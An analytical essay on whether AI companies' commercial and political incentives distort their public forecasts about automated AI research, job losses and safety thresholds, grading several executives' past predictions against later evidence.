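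In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went much further, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab that had built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Sacks called this plan regulatory capture as well.

Whether the wait would protect Anthropic's lead depends on who has to obey it. Suppose Anthropic builds such a model on day 0 and a rival matches it on day 90. Without the rule, Anthropic can start using its model for research 90 days before the rival. If both have to wait 90 days, they start on day 90 and day 180, and Anthropic keeps its lead. If the rival is in a country without the rule, both start on day 90 and Anthropic loses its lead. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want the rule to cover every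 competitor, and to keep supporting chip controls against those the rule can't cover, though someone worried only about safety would want the same things.

The plan would also have drawbacks for Anthropic. Evaluators with the same access as employees would see its failures and trade secrets. The company has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases to pay for, and slower progress could slow its sales. But a general slowdown would let all the big labs spend less on competing with each other, which is one reason competition authorities are wary when rivals agree to restrain themselves. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries about the opposite problem from Sacks, and complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone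 does their job.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Their suggested measure, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

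A limit on capability restrains the leading company first, and by Karpf's account Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. The proposal therefore suits OpenAI, just as a delay that preserves every company's position suits Anthropic. Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued against relying on the measure (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He said that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A model can get much better at programming this way without getting better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures.

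Kaplan had a motive to oppose a limit that might restrict Anthropic first. But other researchers can test his objections, and a company that only wanted to avoid the limit could have accepted a measure with a large loophole and not mentioned the loophole.

Observers can easily find a commercial motive for each of these proposals, which is a reason not to read too much into any one motive. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that on 28 July Zuckerberg described widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Meta has a commercial motive too, since it would be one of the companies supplying that technology. Almost any serious AI policy helps some lab, and executives may sincerely favour the policies that their own companies are well placed to follow.

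### What Anthropic's positions have cost it

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 suggests that the company does not talk about national security only to win favour. Talks between the two broke down over limits on how the military could use Anthropic's models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label that would in effect cut it off from government work (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had the same red lines as Anthropic, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance.

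Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will give up money and political goodwill for some of its principles. It is only indirect evidence about timelines, because the dispute was over how the military could use AI, not over when more powerful AI would arrive. Anthropic also continued to do military work. By June it had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations (Goldstein). *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) cites a researcher who studied heavily redacted military contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and who thought they cast doubt on the limits the labs said they had imposed.

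Warnings can also lead a government to act against the company that gives them. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic published its essay on recursive self-improvement, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Goldstein says the department cited undefined national security concerns, so the order may have had nothing to do with the essay. Even so, a lab that tells officials its technology will soon be dangerous gives them a reason to restrict that lab as well as its competitors.

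Amodei says that arguing for regulation has led people to accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He has an interest in presenting his company as a victim, but Sacks's attacks are public and came from inside the White House. If Anthropic wanted influence over this administration, arguing for regulation was a poor way to get it, though the company might still expect to benefit from state laws or a later president.

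Many employees share their leaders' worries. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking Washington to support international tools for slowing AI development. Within the week, Axios reported more than 1,200 signatories. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, and a group this large is unlikely to be following a secret marketing plan. They were not defying their employers, however. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the letter. Because of the selection effect, the signatures are better evidence that the signatories are sincere than that they are right.

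### The same early date, opposite policies

In March 2025 Anthropic used the prospect of powerful AI by 2027 to argue for 50 gigawatts of new power. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, later argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should make policy faster because AI already wrote most of the code at major AI companies. By September 2026 he was using the speed of AI progress to argue for slowing down. OpenAI asked for 100 gigawatts a year in October 2025 and proposed limits on AI's abilities in November 2026.

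These positions can be consistent. A country that is well ahead of China can give up part of its lead to work on safety, and new power stations can serve hospitals and businesses while labs train new models more slowly. The evidence had also changed by the autumn of 2026. But the policy an official draws from a predicted date depends on what they fear most. An official who expects automated research in 2028 has a reason to build faster if they mainly fear that China will get there first, or to slow down if they mainly fear that nobody will be able to control the result.

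A near date makes almost any request to government more urgent, so a lab doesn't need a different date for each campaign. Anthropic's dates stayed broadly similar while its policies changed, which is evidence that it did not invent them for a particular bill. That doesn't rule out a constant bias towards early dates, since a lab that always exaggerated by two years would also look consistent.

Officials can partly protect themselves against a wrong forecast by asking which policies would still be worthwhile if powerful AI arrived ten years later than predicted. Federal testing probably would be, since the government could keep using the staff and laboratories. Chip controls would look much worse, because China would have a decade to catch up. People who want to sell chips to China or avoid new rules have the opposite incentive, to persuade officials that powerful AI is a long way off.

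## When companies play claims down

AI companies sometimes also have a reason to make automation sound distant or harmless. In spring 2026, as voters turned against AI and two labs prepared to sell shares, several executives who had predicted heavy job losses began to sound more hopeful. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that Altman and Amodei were admitting they had been wrong, though only Altman had said so.

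### The retreat on job losses

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Claim about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | Axios | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years |
| June 2025 | Altman | His brother's podcast | "A lot of jobs will go away", but people will keep finding new things to do |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Readers of his essay | AI is a general substitute for human labour and could create a lasting underclass |
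| 5 May 2026 | Amodei | Bankers and reporters | Automating 90% of a job may make workers ten times as productive |
| 25 May 2026 | Chris Olah, Anthropic | The Vatican | There is a "real possibility" of job losses on a very large scale |
| 26 May 2026 | Altman | An Australian bank's conference | He no longer expects a "jobs apocalypse" |
| 10 June 2026 | Amodei | Policymakers | There is a "decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss |

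Altman retreated modestly. He told Matt Comyn, the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He also said the danger might still arrive. Even in 2025, he had expected new kinds of work to replace the old.

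Amodei changed his emphasis more than his view. On 5 May he cited the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal advice gets cheaper and people may buy so much more of it that the lawyers keep their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei undercut this argument almost at once by adding that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption". Five weeks later Amodei renewed his warning, adding in a footnote that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox. Puri (2026) was still reporting the warning in late November, in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*.

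The commitment to a number and a date did disappear. In its Economic Policy Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) set out what governments should do if unemployment reached about 5% or about 10%, without forecasting either. It said it could not tell how many jobs AI would displace. At 10%, it would support regulation to slow job losses, provided the rules applied to every company. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* that the company also promised an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects. That is roughly one day's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, so it is not a very costly signal of concern.

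### Why the tone changed

Altman's own explanation was that the job losses hadn't happened, although he cited no figures. The available data mostly support him. US unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026. The Yale Budget Lab, a research group, found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people in the jobs most exposed to AI stayed unemployed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* mentioned a separate study that found the slump among programmers, writers and other exposed workers began before ChatGPT existed.

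There was some evidence of harm. Technology companies laid off more than 115,000 people in the first five months of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese article on the retreat, cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was eliminating a net 16,000 US jobs a month, mostly affecting young and entry-level workers. At that rate, unemployment in a labour force of about 170 million would take around 50 years to rise from 4.2% to 10%, so job losses would have to speed up enormously for Amodei's forecast to come true.

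The data explain the direction of Altman's change better than its timing, since the Yale group had already reported much the same result in October 2025. They also gave Amodei less reason to retreat, because his forecast runs to 2030. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but unemployment could stay steady for that year and still rise sharply by 2030. The two men's differing public emphasis suggests that Anthropic had not settled on a single message for its share sale.

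Many commentators thought the share sales explained the softer tone. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* noted that the change came just before OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public, and as consumers grew more hostile. But investors may not prefer reassurance, since a forecast of mass job losses also indicates how much work AI might take over, and so how much employers might pay for it. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, suggested that such forecasts may have helped justify AI companies' high valuations.

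Critics made the opposite argument in November. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview that nearly everyone would very likely become unemployable. Wilkins (2026) objected in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”* that Lin was speaking days before the share sale and stood to gain if investors thought Anthropic's AI was powerful. If a share sale can explain both reassuring and alarming statements, it doesn't help predict either.

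The dates don't fit well either with the idea that executives soften their claims because of a planned share offering. Amodei renewed his warning nine days after Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, when concern about the offering should have made him more careful. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had predicted that AI would automate most office tasks within a year to 18 months. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that by June he too was retreating. Microsoft has been listed since 1986, so it had no initial offering to prepare for.

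Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the clearest counterexample. He issued his warning a week before Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 and a day before Altman's retreat, and the company published the speech on its website. As a founder, he stood to gain or lose a great deal from the offering. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* described the two companies as splitting into rival camps that week, which fits the evidence better than a joint retreat. Olah gave no date or percentage, though, so his warning would be hard to disprove. In the same speech, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading lab, including his own, faces commercial and political pressures that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing".

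The best evidence of a deliberate change of message comes from OpenAI. In April 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the public talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences, and that AI companies had to do much better at explaining why the technology would be good for people. A recent NBC News poll had found that 26% of US voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. About six weeks later, Altman gave his more hopeful account of jobs and contrasted it with the apocalypse that "some of the companies in our space" talk about, a contrast that was useful to OpenAI as a competitor of Anthropic.

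Lehane asked for a better explanation of AI's benefits, not for anyone to change a forecast. He also complained that extreme predictions had failed to come true, so he may have thought the hopeful message was more accurate. In his June essay, Amodei rejected "completely" the idea that the industry needed better marketing, a remedy like Lehane's, and wrote that people worry about AI because the risks are real. Lichtenberg had suggested in May that Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon and its other political troubles might have made optimism useful. Anthropic still had those troubles when Amodei returned to his warning.

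Fear for his own safety could also have influenced Altman. In April attackers threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco home, and within three days someone fired shots there (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*). Hours after the first attack, Altman wrote that anxiety about AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Fortune (2026) reported. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* replied that Altman and other AI executives had themselves spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. The man accused of the first attack had written about human extinction, so changing a forecast about office jobs would probably not calm someone like him. But an executive who has just been attacked may want to sound less alarming about AI in general, including its effect on jobs.

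The speakers' audiences may have been a simpler influence on their tone. Amodei was hopeful at an Anthropic event for the financial industry, on stage with Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase. Altman was hopeful at a conference run by a bank that had already announced that AI was replacing some of its jobs. Employers buying AI have little wish to hear in public that they are about to dismiss half their junior staff. The gloomier statements went to the Church and to policymakers, whom Anthropic wanted to prepare for disruption. Under the two-audience model, speaking in public should limit such tailoring, and Amodei did give the bankers his caveat about speed. The pattern rests on only a few statements, but it fits Amodei's changes of tone better than the share sale does.

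### The research dates stayed put

The dates for automated research hardly changed, though a general campaign to make AI sound less alarming would have softened them too. According to Axios, Amodei expected in January that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive within a year or two. In June he wrote that the world would probably get one if current trends continued "for only a year or two longer". Taken literally, that is five months later, but the phrase is too loose to show that he had changed his mind. OpenAI kept its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark published his 60% estimate for the end of 2028 in the same month that his colleague Amodei talked about the Jevons paradox. Altman told Comyn that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and wrong about its effects on society.

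Incentives could explain why companies played down only their claims about jobs. Forecasts of unemployment frighten voters, while few voters have heard of automated AI research, and investors like the prospect of it. But honest forecasters could also have revised only their job claims, because new employment figures are evidence about jobs and provide little evidence about when AI will be able to run a research project.

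Someone could also reasonably expect both few job losses and very fast research. Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that a system can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest, that person can produce ten times as much. No lawyer would lose a job if customers wanted ten times as much legal advice, and AI research could go ten times as fast.

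Waiting for experiments reduces how much AI speeds up research. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, and AI cuts the other half by 90%. A project that took 100 days would then take 55, which is about 1.8 times as fast. A small change in that speedup can have large consequences under the labs' own safety policies.

### Why a lab might want to stay below the line

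Like Anthropic's safety policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for automated research. The OpenAI definitions below come from the April 2025 version.

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast and AI plausibly accounts for much of the gain | Record critical development work, monitor staff and AI systems for threats, test alignment more systematically |
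| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

These rules give a lab an incentive to decide that it has not reached a threshold. The incentive is strongest at OpenAI's Critical level, because halting development while rivals continue could leave the company behind. A lab may also think that the precautions are a waste of effort. Amodei wrote in June that, under a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance work. He has seen this happen at his own company and may well be right, but believing it also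 serves a regulated company's interests.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, had been "instrumental in creating itself", but the accompanying safety document said that the model did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. Both statements can be true. The team had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its launch, which falls well short of giving every researcher a skilled assistant, as OpenAI's definition of High requires. But customers saw the more impressive description, while the company's duties depended on the one in the safety document. OpenAI's claim in September to have built a research intern raises the same problem, since an intern that completes tasks lasting several days sounds much like the assistant in the definition of High.

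Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 the same month shows how much room there is for judgement. One threshold, from an older version of its policy, was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, and five initially said that the model could already do this or probably could within three months, given better supporting software. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic followed up with all five. It reported that each had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and concluded that the model did not meet it.

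The five may have been mistaken. However, Anthropic described no similar check on the 11 who said no, and questioning only the people who say yes can lower the count but never raise it. Motivated reasoning works this way even among honest people. Outsiders know about the check only because Anthropic published it, along with a warning that such judgements would become harder.

The dispute over research speed depended on an even finer distinction. METR's factor of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If the true factor could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4, a company can choose the answer it prefers without knowingly saying anything false.

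In November Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold, despite its incentive to stay below it. This is evidence against a determined effort to understate, although METR's review and the share sale had made understatement riskier by then. In June Amodei had also proposed that outside testers check the most powerful models for the ability to automate research, which a lab that wanted to keep assessing its own models would have little reason to do.

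### Why Google DeepMind gives later dates

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei shared a stage with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, and that he still expected Nobel-level AI in 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave a 50% chance that AI would have all of a human's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

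Hassabis attributed the difference to what AI can check. A computer can test whether a program runs or a proof is correct, which makes programming and mathematics easier to automate. In chemistry or physics, someone may have to do an experiment to test an idea. He also thought that AI still lacked the creativity to come up with a good question or theory, and said it remained to be seen whether AI could improve itself without people involved.

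Amodei's and Hassabis's timelines differ partly because they define their targets differently. Amodei's "powerful AI" has to outperform experts at a great many tasks, while Hassabis's AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have, including the kind of originality that produced general relativity. Someone could expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2030 without contradiction. But the two men also disagree about what AI will soon be able to do, since Hassabis doubted that it would soon run its own research.

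Google's advertising income could make Hassabis more cautious, because he doesn't have to persuade investors to fund his lab, but a rich parent company doesn't guarantee restraint. Google's parent, Alphabet, made about $265 billion from advertising in 2024, three-quarters of its revenue, and a profit of $100 billion, while Anthropic and OpenAI had to raise money repeatedly. Yet Meta also relies on advertising, and Mark Zuckerberg gave one of the earliest dates for an AI engineer. Microsoft is just as secure, and Suleyman's forecast was bolder than Amodei's. Alphabet also has huge spending to justify. As of February 2026, it planned $175–185 billion of capital investment for the year.

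Google's antitrust troubles seem to have had little effect on Hassabis's dates, which were similar before and after a major ruling in September 2025. The case gave Google reasons both to play AI down and to play it up. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, which gave the company reason not to boast that it would soon own the most powerful technology in history. But in the September 2025 ruling, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors in search. Google therefore had something to gain from the idea that AI was about to change everything, as long as its rivals might be the ones to do it.

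Other people at Google give earlier dates than Hassabis. At a company event in May 2025, an interviewer asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said just before, and Hassabis said just after. DeepMind's Shane Legg has long given even odds of AGI by 2028, though his definition of AGI is less demanding. All three are at Google, so neither its advertising business nor its antitrust lawyers can explain why their dates differ.

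Scientific judgement fits the evidence better. Hassabis and Legg described AGI as a 20-year project when they started DeepMind in 2010, four years before Google bought it, and Hassabis has kept roughly to that schedule since. He also won a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, a field where experiments are slow, and that experience matches his reasons for doubt. But a scientific background can't fully explain his view, because Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and reached the opposite conclusion.

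Hassabis may also be engaging in wishful thinking. He said at Davos that society would benefit from a slower pace than even he was predicting. Amodei replied that he would prefer Hassabis's timeline too, but did not adopt it. The consistency of Hassabis's forecasts over 16 years is good evidence that he did not invent his dates for Google's benefit, but it doesn't show that they are right.

### Why understatement is hard to catch

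Suppose a lab privately expects to have an automated AI researcher in 2028. If it publicly promises one by 2026 and fails, the mistake will be obvious once the date passes. If it says 2032 and succeeds in 2028, it can say that progress surprised everyone, and few people will complain that it was early. Outsiders may not even know that it succeeded, because a lab can use an automated researcher internally without selling it.

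A lab that keeps its forecasts to itself is even harder to identify. Reporters could write about Altman's change of mind because he had made earlier public statements they could compare it with. An executive who expected mass unemployment in 2025 but said nothing would not appear in those articles. Labs can also keep quiet about research timelines, so a list of public claims can make the industry look more confident than it is, or fail to show that its most worried members have stopped talking.

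The penalties are also uneven. Investors can sue a lab for leaving important facts out of its S-1, but only if it sells shares to the public. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That sum would matter little to a company that could lose months of development by crossing a threshold, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that a cautious judgement was false.

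Outsiders usually need a company's internal information to detect an understatement. METR was able to argue that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration because METR had read the unredacted version. Staff surveys, internal forecasts and records of how much research AI does would allow similar checks at other companies, but each company decides whether to share them, and a company with more to hide has less reason to agree.

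## How past claims turned out, and how they compare with other forecasts

If incentives push AI companies to announce early dates, what they predict should mostly happen later than they said. Enough deadlines have passed for a first check. The table grades nine prominent claims as of 5 December 2026. The oldest comes from Elon Musk's interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

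| Claim | Deadline | Later change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human | "Probably" 2025, or within two years | New date of 2026 or 2027 | Late |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: it becomes possible to build an agent with a good mid-level engineer's skills | End of 2025 | Played down how widely anyone would use it | Probably late |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Narrowed to Anthropic and some companies it works with | Late; Anthropic reported 90% for itself in October 2026 |
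| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | None | Too hedged to grade |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Amodei's wording in June 2026 allowed until mid-2028 | Still open |
| OpenAI, October 2025: AI research intern | September 2026 | "Autonomous" became "under human direction" | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None | Still open |
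| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any human | End of 2027 at the latest | None | Still open |
| Clark, May 2026: AI able to train its own successor | End of 2028 (about 60%) | None | Still open |

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He did not say whose code he meant, and his audience would naturally have assumed he meant code in general.

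By that standard he was wrong. In September 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast, and its answer gave the forecast an F. Citing industry surveys, the answer estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share could be well above 25% and still fall far short of 90%. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, told the reporters that AI might well be drafting 90% of the code behind the visible parts of websites and apps, but he thought the share was much lower for the systems underneath.

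That month Amodei narrowed the claim to his own company, saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was now writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". News articles repeated the "absolutely true" remark without this qualification.

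In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim against these remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of the merged code (code added to a shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. Counting every useful line, including throwaway scripts, would bring the share closer to 90%, but few listeners would have understood the claim that way.

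Anthropic's own figures kept rising.

| When | Who gave the figure | AI's share of Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% on many teams |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% of merged code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% of merged code |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, in its S-1 | 90% |

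The first and fifth figures come from Anthropic's June 2026 essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* pointed out that nobody had audited them. The S-1 figure is stronger evidence because Anthropic is legally liable for it.

The forecast was therefore false by its September 2025 deadline, even at Anthropic. It came true there later, probably 14 to 19 months after Amodei made it, but Anthropic's figures don't show that it has come true for the software industry as a whole. A fair assessment of the forecast has to include both the missed deadline and the 90% in the S-1.

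In October 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic would take 9 to 15 months from the date of Amodei's forecast to reach 90%. This was much closer than Amodei's estimate, but still a few months early if Anthropic reached 90% only in the autumn of 2026. Greenblatt read "three to six months" as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. This means, roughly, that he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did.

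The October statement is more troubling than the March forecast because Anthropic could measure how much of its code AI was already writing, whereas anyone can sincerely misjudge the future. Redwood Research noted that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that he had been right and that AI was moving fast, and worried more about his reluctance to admit the error than about the error itself. On the other hand, he qualified the statement as soon as Benioff questioned it, when someone set on deceiving people would have simply confirmed it. Greenblatt advised trusting precise figures in Anthropic's technical documents and giving much less weight to an executive's remarks in interviews.

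Even if the 90% claim had been accurate, it would have meant a smaller gain in productivity than it suggested. Greenblatt guessed that AI would make engineers less than twice as productive at a company where it wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its research-intern goal. When the company announced the goal in October 2025, Jakub Pachocki said it required only a system that would meaningfully speed up the company's researchers.

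*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already reported the more precise standard in March, that an intern should handle tasks that take a person a few days, so OpenAI did not invent it in September to fit its results. But the goal in March was an "autonomous" intern. In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that works "under human direction", which is easier to achieve.

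That change matters because OpenAI found that people had intervened in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Tasks lasting a few days are longer still, and OpenAI wrote that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Human interns also ask for help, and an intervention might be anything from giving a one-line answer to rescuing a failing task. The finding is consistent with the September definition, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "autonomous".

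OpenAI did all the measuring itself, using an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so the published success rates will be too high if agents fail more often at work that is hard to check. The definition also has no minimum success rate, so a system that "can" carry out research tasks might do so nine times in ten or one time in three.

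OpenAI has better evidence that it met Pachocki's looser standard. At the start of 2026, its typical researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they had more computing power too. Fewer people came to some teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

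The most quoted figure, 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, is less informative. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such numbers.

OpenAI very probably built something that speeds up its researchers, and did so on time, but whether that is an autonomous intern is unproven. Three weeks later Altman told an audience of developers, without qualification, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). The success is also weak evidence on whether incentives skew OpenAI's dates, because a company that sets a goal, refines the definition and measures the result has many ways to avoid reporting a miss. However, OpenAI has admitted to missing earlier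 goals.

### Zuckerberg's engineer, Musk's dates and Anthropic's powerful AI

Mark Zuckerberg told investors only that an agent with a mid-level engineer's skills would become "possible to build" in 2025. That claim is hard to grade because nobody can prove that such an agent was impossible to build.

The evidence suggests that no such agent existed by the end of that year. According to the Tom's Hardware article, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a success rate of about 26% in November 2025. A good mid-level engineer would be expected to do better than that, although Anthropic's hardest tasks may defeat many good engineers. On this evidence, Zuckerberg was wrong by months rather than years, and another company's model reached the level he had predicted.

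Musk has moved his date several times. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year", or within two years. In January 2026 he said it could happen by the end of that year and would happen by 2027 at the latest. Over those five and a half years, his latest date moved back by about two and a half years. He did not define "smarter", so a defender could point to fields in which AI already outperforms nearly everyone. But in results that Jack Clark cited, AI systems still scored only about half as well as human researchers at improving small language models in April 2026, when Musk's two-year window closed. If "smarter" includes being better at AI research, the 2024 forecast missed its deadline.

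Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 is still unresolved. Greenblatt proposed that everyone should consider it wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do virtually all AI research by itself. In late 2025, Redwood Research also worked backwards from March 2027 to identify the milestones that should come first.

- **September 2026:** research engineers work about five times as fast as they would without AI, and AI usually completes engineering tasks that would take a person many months.
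- **December 2026:** AI does virtually all research engineering by itself.
- **February 2027:** AI does virtually all AI research by itself.

Events have matched only part of this. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's staff were informally reporting by autumn 2026 that AI made them about 12 times as fast, which would be well ahead of the September milestone. But agents at OpenAI were still getting help with tasks that take a day, far short of many months, and by 5 December no lab had announced that it had automated research engineering. Anthropic's date still looks early, but more plausible than when Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance.

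### How much late misses can prove

All three misses in the table were late, as one would expect if incentives made the announced dates too early. But if early and late misses were equally common, all three would still be late one time in eight.

Most of these claims could be wrong only by predicting too early a date. A claim that something will happen by September is wrong only if it happens later or not at all. A forecast can be too slow only if it gives probabilities or a range. Clark gave a 30% chance that AI would train its own successor in 2027, so if it does, people can fairly say he was a little too cautious, while OpenAI would simply have beaten its deadline.

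Forecasters with no lab to finance can also predict progress too early. In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of predicted progress would take about 18 months. They later raised the figure to 75%. They were grading their own work, but they had little reason to make their forecast look too fast.

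Amodei's forecast was much less accurate by the same measure. The midpoint of his range was four and a half months, but it actually took 14 to 19, so progress was between a quarter and a third as fast as he predicted. The difference could be due to a commercial motive or to chance, since this compares one forecast with an average of many, and a delay of a few months makes a much bigger proportional difference to a short forecast than to a long one.

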